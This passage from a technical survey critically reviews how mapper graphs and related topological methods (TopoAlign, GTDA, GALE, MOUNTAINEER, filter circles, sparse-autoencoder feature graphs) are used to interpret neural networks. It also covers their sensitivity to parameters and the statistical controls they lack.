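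Both graphs were chain-shaped, with finer structure where images and captions were close. Much of this similarity follows from the lens, which has the same value for an image and its caption. The two therefore always fall into the same slices, and the graphs would correspond along the chain even if the clusters within each slice were unrelated. Randomly swapping captions within each slice would show how many matches arise this way.

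TopoAlign found 24 pairs of regions, including eight one-to-one matches, five fan-ins, six fan-outs and three vanishing components. In one crossing, the image graph grouped pictures of a woman beside a fire hydrant with other pictures of women, while the caption graph grouped their captions with captions about hydrants. The lens cannot explain this difference, because the difference is in how the vectors cluster within the slices.

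A component can vanish even when the embeddings still represent its content. For example, CLIP's text vectors still represented the buses in one group of photographs, but the group had no counterpart among the captions, only because the captions mentioned different details and were scattered over several clusters.

In a fan-in, pictures of tennis players, indoor rooms, trains and dining tables all corresponded to one supernode of captions. GPT-4o summarised these captions as "urban or outdoor settings with people engaging in various activities", which does not fit indoor rooms. Yan and colleagues conclude that captions describe varied scenes in coarse terms. In the opposite case, one node of images corresponded to separate groups of captions about park benches, video games, zebras and cats. These examples do not suggest that either image or caption vectors are more detailed overall.

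### Five experts

Four doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher tried TopoAlign, each for 30 minutes after a 15-minute tutorial. All five were familiar with neural network representations but not with mapper graphs. They found that the joint layout made it easier to see which parts of the graphs corresponded, and they liked the automatic search for regions. Opinions of the supernode view were mixed, and one participant misunderstood what the links between supernodes meant.

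Another participant, E3, initially assumed that nodes drawn close together represented similar clusters. The joint layout may encourage this mistake, because similar positions across the two drawings suggest shared inputs, even though distances within one drawing mean little.

E1 asked for a quantitative measure of alignment. The study recorded only first impressions and did not test whether the participants' conclusions about the models were correct.

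### Comparison with CKA

The usual way to compare two layers is to compute a single similarity score. A widely used one is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let Y be the same for another layer. After shifting every column to an average of zero, the linear version of CKA is

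‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is equivalent to computing the dot product of every pair of inputs in each layer and measuring how well the two sets of dot products agree. The score runs from 0 to 1. It does not change if a layer's cloud rotates or if all its coordinates grow by the same factor, and the layers can have different numbers of neurons.

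Suppose one layer has a single neuron that gives inputs A and B the value 1 and inputs C and D the value −1. Another layer keeps this neuron and adds a second, which gives A and C the value 1 and B and D the value −1. The inputs form two groups in the first layer and four separate points in the second. The CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71. The score is the same if the layers are reversed, so that four points merge into two groups. TopoAlign could distinguish these cases as fan-outs and fan-ins, and would list the inputs involved.

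One advantage of CKA is that Kornblith and colleagues tested it on a problem with a known answer. If two copies of a network are trained from different random weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the same layer of the other. CKA identified these pairs reliably, while several older scores did not. The transport distance could be tested the same way, for example on the 100 copies of ResNet-18 that Purvine and colleagues trained, but Zhou and colleagues compared only the layers of a single network.

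*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA score of two otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that duplicated or unequally scaled features also affect the score. Mapper has the same problems, because noise and scaling also change the Euclidean distances that DBSCAN uses.

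The two approaches would work well together. If CKA between epochs 2 and 6 were close to 1, many of the splits in the mapper graphs might come from small movements across the threshold ε, while a much lower score would make a large reorganisation more plausible. Yan and colleagues do not report this score or give a baseline for how many splits and merges to expect by chance. Comparing two BERT-base models at epoch 6, fine-tuned with different random seeds, would provide that baseline.

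## Graphs built from predictions, weights and learned features

Most of the graphs described so far group activation vectors and slice them by length. They don't show directly where a network's answer changes, which features of an input led to the answer, or what the network has learned apart from the inputs someone chose to test. Other graphs address these questions by changing the lens, the points or both:

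| One point | Lens | What a node groups |
|---|---|---|
| An input, linked to inputs with similar embeddings | Predicted probability of each class | Inputs with similar embeddings and predictions |
| The explanation of one prediction | Predicted probability | Inputs with similar predictions and explanations |
| A small table of convolutional weights | First two PCA directions | Similar patterns of weights |
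| A feature learned by a sparse autoencoder | Not stated | Similar features |

### Slicing by predictions

Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, use a network's class probabilities as lenses, one for each class. Ordinary mapper can handle several lenses by cutting each into intervals and taking every combination, but ten lenses with ten intervals each give ten billion combinations. Most of these contain few inputs or none, and Liu and colleagues found that the resulting graphs consisted largely of tiny components. Their own method, GTDA (graph-based topological data analysis), cuts only where the predictions vary most:

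1. Link each input to its nearest neighbours in embedding space. For images, Liu and colleagues use five neighbours.
2. List the predicted probability of every class for each input. Average these values with those of the neighbours several times, then rescale each class's values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Take a connected part of the neighbour graph and find the class whose values have the widest range there. Divide this range into two halves that overlap slightly.
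4. Within each half, keep only the links between inputs in that half. Each connected piece becomes a new group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every group has at most K inputs or nearly uniform predictions.
6. Merge very small groups with neighbouring ones, then draw the nodes and edges as in ordinary mapper.
7. Attach very small components to nearby ones with extra edges.

The averaging in step 2 follows the rule

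P⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α)P + αD⁻¹AP⁽ᵗ⁾

where P is the table of original predictions and D⁻¹A replaces each input's values with the average of its neighbours' values. With α = 0.5, an image that the network gives a 0.9 probability of being a gas pump, and whose neighbours average 0.3, has a value of 0.6 after one round. The smoothing prevents sharp jumps between neighbours, but it also means that the lens no longer equals the network's own prediction.

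Liu and colleagues call the finished graph a Reeb network. Step 4 needs no clustering radius because the neighbour links already determine which inputs belong together. The edges added in step 7 may join nodes that share no inputs, so they need careful interpretation.

When the lens is the L2 norm, colouring the nodes by prediction would not stop inputs with very different predictions from sharing a slice. GTDA separates such inputs and keeps the links between neighbouring groups, so it can show where similar inputs begin to receive different predictions.

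### Estimating which predictions are wrong

The Reeb network also gives an error estimate for each prediction, based on the labels of nearby training examples. The program links the individual inputs, using the neighbour links inside each node and the extra edges. Each training example starts with a weight of 1 for its label. The weights then spread along the links for 10 or 20 rounds, by the same averaging rule as before, and the program rescales each input's weights to add up to 1. The estimated error is 1 minus the weight of the predicted class. If an image classified as "gas pump" ends up with 0.2 for "gas pump" and 0.8 for "chain saw", its estimated error is 0.8.

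Liu and colleagues used the AUC to compare this estimate with the model's own uncertainty. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong prediction above a randomly chosen correct one. For 1,000 points in an artificial spiral with three classes, the AUC was 0.95 for GTDA and 0.87 for model uncertainty. For 23,376 variants of the gene BRCA1, which a model had classified as harmful or not, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.66. Reversing the most suspect predictions raised test accuracy on the gene variants from 78% to 86%.

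The comparison favours GTDA, because its estimate uses the training labels a second time and model uncertainty does not. Spreading the same labels over the original neighbour graph, without any slicing, would show how much the Reeb network contributes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can produce similar estimates, but argue that a map gives users a reason to trust the estimates. A user can zoom in on a suspect prediction and see that no training example nearby has the predicted label.

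### Seven cars labelled "cassette player"

The main image experiment used ResNet50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, which had been trained on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues retrained ResNet50's last layer on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, 12,894 training images and 500 test images. They used PCA to reduce the embeddings from 2,048 to 128 dimensions and stopped splitting groups at 25 images.

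While browsing a component of mostly "gas pump" predictions, they found seven pictures of cars labeled "cassette player". They suspect the pictures came from sale listings that mentioned the car's cassette player.

They then retrained the last layer 100 times. On average, the network's prediction differed from the label for only 1.3 of the seven images, so it usually classified these cars as cassette players, matching their labels. A list of misclassified images would therefore have missed most of them. The graph was more useful here than in the earlier studies of adversarial training and BERT-Tiny, where such a list would have served about as well.

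In all 100 graphs, at least four of the seven images lay close together in one component, next to images from another class, and in 74 graphs all seven did. But retraining only the last layer leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the 100 graphs presumably shared the same neighbour links and differed only in their lenses. Networks trained from different starting weights would be a harder test.

Liu and colleagues also drew 10,000 random groups of seven images, and none met the same criteria. This is unsurprising, since seven random images from a component are rarely close together. A more informative test would be to count how many other tight groups at the borders between classes have correct labels.

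For comparison, they built an ordinary mapper graph of the same images with ten intervals per lens. It had ten large components, one for each class, and no visible subgroups. About 28% of the images were in tiny components or discarded as noise. They report only one setting for this graph, although they had tuned GTDA by hand. When tuning, they advise using smaller groups or less overlap if classes are clearly mixed, so a lack of mixing in the final graph is not good evidence that the network separates the classes well.

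### Wrong labels in chest X-rays

A collection of 112,120 chest X-rays provides a test with known answers. A text-mining program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Experts later checked 810 of the test images and found that 222 were wrongly labeled as normal or abnormal.

Liu and colleagues flagged a label when it contradicted the error estimate. For example, if the estimated error is 0.1 but the label implies that the prediction is wrong, the label itself may be wrong. This procedure flagged 265 of the 810 labels, of which 138 (52%) were wrong. Those 138 made up 62% of all the wrong labels. Choosing 265 labels at random would have found about 73 wrong ones.

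The result is useful for deciding which images an expert should check first, but not for correcting labels automatically. In Liu and colleagues' example component, 14 of 17 flags were correct, much better than the overall rate.

GTDA can also compare two models by using both sets of predictions as lenses. Liu and colleagues compared ResNet50 with the older AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet images, using 2,000 lenses, and the calculation took about seven hours. Among images of screwdrivers, AlexNet was accurate mainly when both the handle and the tip were clearly visible, while ResNet50 also recognised groups of images that showed only part of the tool. The overall accuracy for the class would show that ResNet50 is better but wouldn't identify the kinds of image on which it does better.

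### Explanations as points

Two inputs can receive the same prediction for different reasons. Activation vectors do not show these reasons directly, because their coordinates correspond to neurons rather than to input features such as a borrower's income. Feature-attribution methods score each input feature's influence on a particular prediction. LIME, for instance, makes many slightly altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the network's outputs for them. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Different methods often give conflicting scores, and their scores are on different scales.

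*Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues, 2022) introduced GALE to compare local explanation methods over a whole dataset. Each point is the list of attributions for one input, and the lens is the model's predicted probability for one of two classes. GALE builds a mapper graph for each method, then records each component, branch and loop as a pair of numbers, the lens values at which it begins and ends.

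The distance between two methods is the bottleneck distance. It matches the pairs from one graph with those from the other to make the largest mismatch as small as possible, and that mismatch is the distance. If one graph has a loop from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other has one from 0.25 to 0.75, the distance is 0.05. If the second graph has no loop, the distance is half the length of the first graph's loop, or 0.3.

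Some attribution methods measure influence relative to a reference input. Xenopoulos and colleagues made datasets in which an all-zero reference was known to be a bad choice, because zeros determined the correct class. They tried three of these methods with five references each. The three combinations with the zero reference differed clearly from the other twelve.

On seven real datasets, the bottleneck distance between the LIME and SHAP graphs was never more than 0.01, but the two methods could still have disagreed about the features. If a second method gave the same numbers as the first but swapped "income" and "age" for every applicant, the distances between the points would stay the same. The graphs would then be identical and the bottleneck distance would be zero, even though the explanations contradicted each other.

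Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues (2024) address this weakness with MOUNTAINEER, an interactive tool that shows two graphs side by side. When a user selects nodes in one graph, the tool colours the other to show where the same inputs lie. It also displays those inputs' feature values and the attributions from both methods. Yan and colleagues point out that users still have to work out by hand which nodes correspond.

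### One prediction, two reasons

Solunke and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to a small neural network that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, using 9,871 credit applications with 24 features each. Five methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, produced Mapper graphs that were simple chains of nodes, and they agreed on the four most important features. The other two, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how quickly the prediction changes as each feature changes, and their graphs contained loops.

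The two sides of a loop cover the same range of predicted probabilities but contain different explanations. One side of the Vanilla Gradient loop contained applicants with a recent credit inquiry, and the time since that inquiry was their most important feature. Applicants on the other side had their last inquiry further in the past, and it hardly mattered. The loops in the SmoothGrad graph had the same cause.

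Han and colleagues had already shown in theoretical work that the five agreeing methods approximate the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, while the other two approximate the gradient alone. According to Solunke and colleagues, multiplying by a low value hides the influence of a recent inquiry. The two outlying methods found a pattern that the other five missed, which is a problem for Xenopoulos and colleagues' advice to be cautious with any method that deviates from the consensus.

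The tool can also compare models. Solunke and colleagues trained six models to predict employment from census data on 159,299 adults in New York State, and explained the predictions mostly with LIME. One branch in the AdaBoost model's graph contained young people with cognitive difficulties and above-average schooling. AdaBoost classified all of them as unemployed, although 10% had jobs, so the researchers checked everyone in the test set with a cognitive difficulty. Of those who had jobs, the six models classified between 74% and about 95% as unemployed. A table of error rates by group would show the same problem, but only if someone thought to check this group.

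Three experts praised the tool after a guided demonstration of the credit example, though one who mainly uses SHAP saw little need to compare it with other methods. Capital One, a bank with an interest in explaining credit decisions, funded both projects, and one of its employees co-authored both papers. GALE and MOUNTAINEER have so far handled only tabular data and two-class predictions, so they do not yet apply directly to images or text.

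### Circles of convolutional weights

Both kinds of graph depend on a chosen set of inputs, but a graph of the network's weights can show what a layer learned during training without using any inputs.

In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) treated each spatial filter, a 3 × 3 table of weights in a convolutional layer, as a point in nine dimensions. A filter multiplies each value in a small patch of the layer's input by a weight and adds the results. They shifted each filter's weights to an average of zero and scaled all filters to the same length, so that filters differed only in their pattern of weights. They then kept only the filters in the densest regions and built mapper graphs with the first two PCA directions as lenses.

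For the first layer of 100 small networks trained on MNIST digits, the densest 30% of the filters, 1,920 in all, formed a circle. The filters around it detect edges in different directions. An ideal version of such a filter has the weights

w(x, y) = x cos θ + y sin θ

where x and y are −1, 0 or 1 and give the position in the table. At θ = 0, the three columns contain −1, 0 and 1, so the filter responds to patches that become brighter from left to right. Increasing θ rotates the edge, and after a full turn the filter returns to its starting point. Persistent homology also found one long-lasting loop in these filters, so the circle does not depend on the choice of lens.

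The same circle was the dominant structure in 11 of the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a larger image classifier trained on ImageNet. The first layer had too few filters to analyse, and the last had a different structure. Deeper layers also contained other patterns, such as a bright spot and two crossing lines.

The circle describes only the most common filters, because the density step removed 60% to 70% of the filters in these layers. It also doesn't appear in every trained layer. In networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a circle appeared in the first layer after 400 updates but broke apart by 500, and the fully trained networks had five clusters there instead. A circle began to form in the second layer at about 2,000 updates. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that the second layer compensates for what the first one loses. One could test this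 by fixing the first layer's filters in a circle and checking whether the second layer still develops one.

The circle has also led to new network designs. *Topological Deep Learning* (2021) describes layers whose filters are set in advance to points on the circle, so the network doesn't have to learn them. Carlsson and Gabrielsson (2018), in *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, report that using this kind of geometric knowledge speeds up training. It also helped networks trained on MNIST read photographs of house numbers, although their accuracy was still not acceptable. These improvements suggest that the edge filters are useful, but showing that the circle itself matters would require a comparison with ordinary hand-designed edge filters.

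### Sparse-autoencoder features

The activation vector for one word may reflect its grammar, the subject of the text and the previous word. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split such vectors into features, only a few of which are active at a time. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is the direction of a feature, and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero for any given input.

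*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 post, builds a graph from features that OpenAI extracted from GPT-2-small. Each point is a feature, and each node is a group of similar features. To interpret a node, one looks at the words that most often activate its features. The graph can show how individual patterns the model has learned relate, while a graph of activation vectors shows only how combinations of those patterns relate.

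One example from the post is a chain of three groups. The first responds to phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second to words such as "connect", "link" and "belong", and the third to phrases such as "in conjunction with", "listening to" and "according to". The post interprets the chain as a progression from conceptual relationships to more explicit ones.

Grammar explains the groups at least as well, since nearly all these words are commonly followed by "to" or "with". "Listening to" also hardly expresses a relationship more explicitly than "link" does. One could test the two explanations by checking whether the features respond to words that express a relationship without a preposition, such as "resembles".

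BluelightAI published the post and made the graphs with its own software, Cobalt, so it has a commercial interest in the post's claims that raw activations offer little insight and that the method is "quite powerful". The post supports the second claim with only a few selected examples from the densest region of the features.

The graph also depends on how similarity is measured. The post compares features by their activity across a collection of texts, while a notebook released later compares their directions dⱼ. The two measures can differ because features that are often active together may point in different directions. Groups found with the first may reflect words that occur in the same contexts, while groups found with the second may reflect features with similar effects on the model's later layers. A group that appeared in both graphs would be more convincing than one that appeared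 in only one.

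## How far the graphs depend on parameters and sampling

A mapper graph depends on other choices besides the measure of similarity. A branch may reflect how the network represents its inputs, or it may come from the settings or from which inputs were sampled.

### What each choice can do

| Choice | How it can create a structure | How it can remove one |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | A lens that jumps between nearby points puts them in distant slices, so one component breaks into several | A lens that hardly changes along a loop puts the whole loop in one node |
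| Number of intervals | With many intervals, sparse slices break into pieces and form false loops | With few intervals, a whole fork can fit inside one slice |
| Overlap | Above 50%, a point can lie in three slices, and its three nodes form a triangle with no hole behind it | With too little overlap, neighbouring clusters share no points and a branch comes loose |
| Clustering radius | A small radius splits one group into several, which can look like a fork | A large radius merges separate branches |
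| Sample | A few unusual points can bridge two components | A branch disappears if the sample lacks the inputs that form it |

Mapper can easily produce false loops. A narrow slice contains few points, so a chance gap between them can exceed the clustering radius and split one cluster in two. If both pieces share points with the same cluster in the slice above and the same cluster in the slice below, the graph has a loop that isn't in the data.

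*A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* measured how the number of intervals affects the graph, using about 2,100 points from a rolled-up sheet with a hole in it. With height as the lens, the correct graph has one loop, around the hole. Ordinary mapper produced one loop with 6 or 12 intervals, 26 loops with 24 intervals, and 28 loops with 28. Another test on the same kind of sheet gave 11 loops with 25 intervals, so the count also depends heavily on the other settings.

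The height lens also hides a loop, as it did on the doughnut. Persistent homology found two long-lasting loops in the sheet, one around the hole and one created by the spiral. The graph loses the spiral's loop because the points at any one height along the spiral are connected and are grouped into one node.

*TopoAct* used 70 intervals, but its 300,000 vectors and 30% overlap put about 6,000 points in each slice on average, compared with around 100 for the sheet with 24 intervals, so chance gaps are less likely in the crowded middle slices. They remain a real possibility in the slices at either end, which held far fewer points, especially as the points have hundreds of dimensions instead of three.

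### How close a graph comes to the Reeb graph

Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, proved how far a mapper graph can differ from the Reeb graph of the shape behind the data. Their version of mapper links any two points within a distance δ and treats each connected group in a slice as a cluster. The intervals have length r, and neighbouring intervals share a fraction g of that length, which must be less than a half. The points must lie on a smooth, bounded shape, and the pattern of connected pieces may change at only finitely many lens values. The theorem then has three conditions:

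1. The distance δ is small compared with the bends and gaps in the shape.
2. The lens values of any two linked points differ by less than gr, the length of an overlap.
3. Every point of the shape has a data point within δ/4.

If all three hold, the distance between the two graphs is at most

r + 2ω(δ)

where ω(δ) is the most that the lens can change over a distance δ. This is the bottleneck distance that GALE uses, which compares the lens values at which branches and loops begin and end.

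For the L2 norm, ω(δ) is at most δ, because moving a vector by δ changes its length by at most δ. The bound therefore becomes r + 2δ. An unmatched feature makes the bottleneck distance at least half the feature's span, so a branch or loop that spans more than 2r + 4δ must have a counterpart in the Reeb graph, while a shorter one may be an artefact.

The loops in *TopoAct* would find it hard to meet this standard. With an overlap of 30%, the centres of neighbouring intervals are 0.7r apart. A ring of six nodes can rise by at most three intervals before coming back down, so it spans at most 2.1r. This exceeds 2r + 4δ only if δ is less than a fortieth of an interval. For the loop of mammal parts, where the DBSCAN radius was 1,000, each interval would have to be more than 40,000 long, and the norms would have to span about two million. A ring of four nodes can never qualify at this overlap. The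 theorem therefore doesn't support such loops, though it doesn't show that they are false. Yan and colleagues cite this paper as their reason for leaving loops out of *Explainable Mapper*.

### A rule for the settings

Carrière and colleagues also derived a rule that sets the parameters from the data:

1. Choose an overlap between a third and a half.
2. Draw a random subsample of n/(log n)^(1+β) points, where n is the number of points and β is a small positive number. Set δ to the greatest distance from any data point to its nearest neighbour in the subsample.
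3. Find the largest difference in lens value between two points within δ of each other. Make r slightly longer than this difference divided by the overlap.

The experiments in *Statistical Analysis and Parameter Selection for Mapper* set δ, the distance threshold for connecting points, by averaging over 100 subsamples, with the subsample-size parameter β at 0.001. With the same β, each subsample of the 300,000 vectors in *TopoAct* would contain about 24,000 points.

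Because δ is a maximum, a single isolated vector can determine it. The subsample has a 92% chance of omitting that vector, and δ is then at least the distance from the vector to the nearest subsampled point. A large δ merges clusters everywhere else. Carrière and colleagues acknowledge that mapper is sensitive to outliers, and they removed isolated points from a noisy example before building its graph. DBSCAN also discards isolated points, but the theorem does not cover it.

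They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no other method of estimating the Reeb graph has a better worst-case error. For a lens such as the norm, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/b), where n is the number of points and b is approximately the dimension of the shape. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 2^b times as many points, which is four times as many for a surface, about 1,000 times for a ten-dimensional shape, and about a million times for a twenty-dimensional one.

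### Two samples from one distribution

If two researchers photograph different dogs and horses and run the photos through the same network, their graphs should ideally be similar. Brown, Bobrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Convergence and Stability of Random Mapper Graphs*, give conditions under which this should happen with large enough samples. They proved that, as the sample grows, the probability approaches 1 that their graph differs from the Reeb graph by no more than the resolution of the cover, which is roughly the length of its longest interval. If two graphs are each within this distance of the same Reeb graph, they differ from each other by at most twice that distance.

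Their theorem does not require a smooth shape, so it allows a cloud that forks like a Y. The points may lie near the shape instead of exactly on it, provided they are concentrated closely enough around it that noise does not join separate pieces within any slice. This condition often fails when a fork lies exactly at the edge of an interval, and the position of the cover then determines what the graph shows.

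The graph in the theorem is an "enhanced" mapper graph, which keeps more geometric information than an ordinary one. The algorithm estimates the density of the points, discards those in sparse regions, and compares the connected groups at two density levels. The estimate uses balls of radius s, and the proof requires n·s^d to be at least a constant times log n, where n is the number of points and d is the number of coordinates. With 512 coordinates, halving s would take about 10^154 times as many points. The theorem is therefore of very little use for a cloud of 300,000 activation vectors.

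### Do activation vectors meet the assumptions?

Rathore and colleagues decided that they could not rely on the convergence result of Carrière and colleagues for *TopoAct*. The result assumes that the points come from an (a, b)-standard distribution, which means that a ball of radius t around any point of the shape has a probability of at least a·t^b, or of 1 once a·t^b exceeds 1. This condition rules out regions so improbable that a sample would usually miss them. They were willing to assume that activations occupy a bounded region, but they could not verify the (a, b)-standard condition, or that 300,000 vectors were enough to approximate the shape.

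They are right, because checking either assumption would require knowing the shape that the graph is supposed to reveal. They do not mention a further problem. The theory assumes independent points, but tokens in the same sentence influence one another, and the BERT clouds in *TopoAct* contain about 17 tokens per sentence. For images, taking one patch per photograph instead of every patch avoids this problem.

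The rule can still be useful without its guarantee. Applying it to each layer would have given Rathore and colleagues graphs that nobody had tuned by eye. If the leg-face fork had appeared in one of them, the evidence for it would be stronger. Researchers can also check Condition 2 directly on any set of activation vectors, since it involves only the lens values of linked points.

### Confidence in a single branch or loop

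Carrière and colleagues also used the bootstrap to estimate which features of a graph are reliable:

1. Draw n points at random from the data, allowing repeats.
2. Build a new graph from them and measure its bottleneck distance to the original graph.
3. Repeat this 100 times and find the distance η that 85% of the new graphs do not exceed.
4. Treat a branch or loop as significant if it spans more than 2η in lens value.

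In data on 145 people from a diabetes study, the graph's two branches passed the bootstrap test at the 85% level. In 72 photographs of a duck taken from different angles, the graph recovered the expected loop, but there were too few images for the bootstrap to confirm it. A second method, derived from the convergence theorem, gave much wider margins, which were still very large for 10 million points sampled from a Klein bottle.

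Carrière and colleagues left open whether the bootstrap is valid for mapper graphs. It is also less suited to neural networks because it uses the bottleneck distance, which, like the interleaving distance, ignores which inputs a branch contains. A better version would compare the members of each branch and count how often the same two groups separate.

Repeated points cause another problem with DBSCAN, which counts copies as neighbours because they lie at distance zero from each other. Sampling, say, 80% of the inputs without replacement avoids this. No mapper study of neural activations appears to report either kind of confidence estimate.

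### How researchers choose settings

According to Rathore and colleagues, researchers usually run a grid search, trying many combinations of settings and preferring those that give stable structures. Carrière and colleagues object that this approach provides no statistical guarantee and can require testing millions of candidates.

A stable graph can also be misleading, because resampling can show that a structure is fragile but cannot detect an error that every sample repeats. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* distinguishes graphs that vary unpredictably from graphs that are consistently wrong. In 50 resamples of the rolled-up sheet, ball mapper's loop count varied less than ordinary mapper's (standard deviations of 8.8% and 14.9% of the mean), but ball mapper found hundreds of loops in a shape that has one or two.

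Researchers sometimes choose settings to make the graphs easier to read. After a pilot with three users, Yan and colleagues reduced the DBSCAN radius for their expert study to make the graphs less overwhelming. This was sensible for a usable tool, but the boundaries of the components that the experts interpreted then depended partly on readability. Incomplete reporting makes such choices harder to check. Madukpe and colleagues list no lens for more than 20 of the studies in their main table, although some of these, including the original paper by Singh and colleagues, did state one.

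Several methods choose the cover automatically. G-Mapper refines it step by step, testing whether lens values follow a normal distribution and fitting mixtures of normal distributions to place the intervals. This could work poorly when the lens is the L2 norm. The norms in InceptionV1 are already roughly normally distributed, so G-Mapper might refine the cover very little, even if the vectors point in very different directions. But with 300,000 points, the long tails would probably be enough to fail the test, so the number of intervals could depend on sample size.

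D-Mapper scores a graph on two criteria. The silhouette coefficient is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The "topological signal rate" uses bootstrap confidence sets to measure how much of the graph's topology is significant. It is needed because cutting a continuous shape into compact fragments can raise the silhouette score while destroying the shape. Chalapathi and Wang, two members of the *TopoAct* team, later worked on a method that chooses covers with information criteria. Yan and colleagues, including Wang, cite this method but chose the number of intervals and the overlap in advance.

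Another option is to learn the lens, as Deep Graph Mapper does with a graph neural network in order to simplify graphs. If the lens were trained on class labels, single-class branches would no longer be independent evidence about the activations, which would be a serious drawback for interpretation.

### Large coordinates and the norm of a transformer's vectors

It is doubtful that the L2 norm measures the strength of a response in BERT-base, though this is the usual argument for using it. Each layer ends with layer normalisation, which first shifts and rescales every vector so that its coordinates have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This gives every vector almost exactly the same length, √768, or about 27.7. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Differences in norm between tokens come from this last step, so they reflect which coordinates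 are active, not the overall strength of the response.

Transformer embeddings can also have a few coordinates much larger than the rest. Suppose 767 coordinates have a size of 0.5 and one has a value of 15. The large coordinate contributes 225 to the squared norm, and the others contribute about 192 together. If the large coordinate ranges from 13 to 17 across tokens and the others stay the same, the norm ranges from about 19.0 to 21.9. The lens would then sort the tokens mainly by the value of that one coordinate.

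The effect of a large coordinate on clustering depends on the distance measure. If the coordinate is the same for every token, it has no effect on Euclidean distances, but it makes the vectors point in more similar directions. In the example above, two vectors that share the value 15 and are otherwise perpendicular have a cosine similarity of 0.54 instead of 0. If the coordinate varies between tokens, it can dominate Euclidean distances as well.

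Rathore and colleagues also worried that norms tend to be similar in spaces with many dimensions. They found that norms varied enough in InceptionV1 for the lens to be useful, but did not report the same check for BERT. In their studies of language models, neither they nor Yan and colleagues describe a correction for large coordinates or report how much these coordinates contribute to the norm, so it is unclear whether the problem affects the published graphs.

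A simple test would be to remove the few coordinates with the largest average magnitude and rebuild the graph. If the fork between time and place prepositions still appeared, it would not depend on those coordinates. Every coordinate could instead be rescaled to the same variance, but the graph would then change when the point cloud is rotated, which removes one of the main advantages of the L2 norm.

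### Controls, and who has run them

A person who looks through enough graphs will probably find a branch that seems meaningful. Several controls would help to separate such coincidences from real structure:

| Control | What it tests | Closest published work |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Whether nodes are purer than their sizes alone would make them | Majhi, without mapper |
| Untrained network | Whether training produced the structure | *TopoBERT* and Rair and colleagues compared graphs before and after fine-tuning, but started from pretrained models |
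| Resampled inputs | Whether a branch depends on particular inputs | Purvine and colleagues compared ways of choosing patches; *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* resampled an artificial shape |
| Other training seeds | Whether a finding holds beyond one copy of the network | Liu and colleagues retrained only the last layer; Purvine and colleagues used 100 networks, but only for barcodes |
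| Other settings | Whether a branch survives a different lens or cover | Rair and colleagues used six lenses, two of them random; Yan and colleagues varied the number of intervals for one component |
| Plain clustering | Whether slices and edges add anything to the clusters | No direct comparison; several studies compared mapper with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP |

*TopoAct* reports no test with shuffled labels, an untrained network or resampled inputs. It says further analysis is needed to determine how stable the results are when the images or the choice of activation vectors change.

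Shuffling labels takes the least computation of the controls because it requires no new graphs. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real purity, the probability of a purity that high by chance is about 0.001. But even a graph of raw pixels might pass this test, since photographs of ships contain more blue than photographs of deer. An untrained network is a stricter control because its random weights also preserve some of the colour and texture in an image. If its graph separated ships from deer as well as the trained network's graph did, the separation would be little evidence of what the trained network had learned.

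Neither control tests whether the fork is real. Shuffling the labels, for example, leaves every branch in place. A suitable comparison would be an artificial cloud with the same number of points, the same average and the same spread in every direction as the embeddings, but no forks or loops. Running many such clouds through Mapper with the same settings would show how many branches and loops the method produces when the data has none.

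Comparison with plain clustering matters most for fragmented graphs, such as those of BERT-base and the World Factbook, because running DBSCAN once on the whole point cloud might give much the same groups. Where a graph has long branches, the comparison should focus on its edges. One could connect each DBSCAN cluster to its nearest clusters and check whether the same forks appear.

Computing time is not a major obstacle to most of these controls. The *TopoAct* graphs took between 15 and 30 minutes each on large servers, so 100 resamples of one layer would have taken one or two days. For the World Factbook data, 100 resamples would take a few minutes on a laptop. Training many networks from different seeds takes longer, but Purvine and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-18, so it is feasible for small models.
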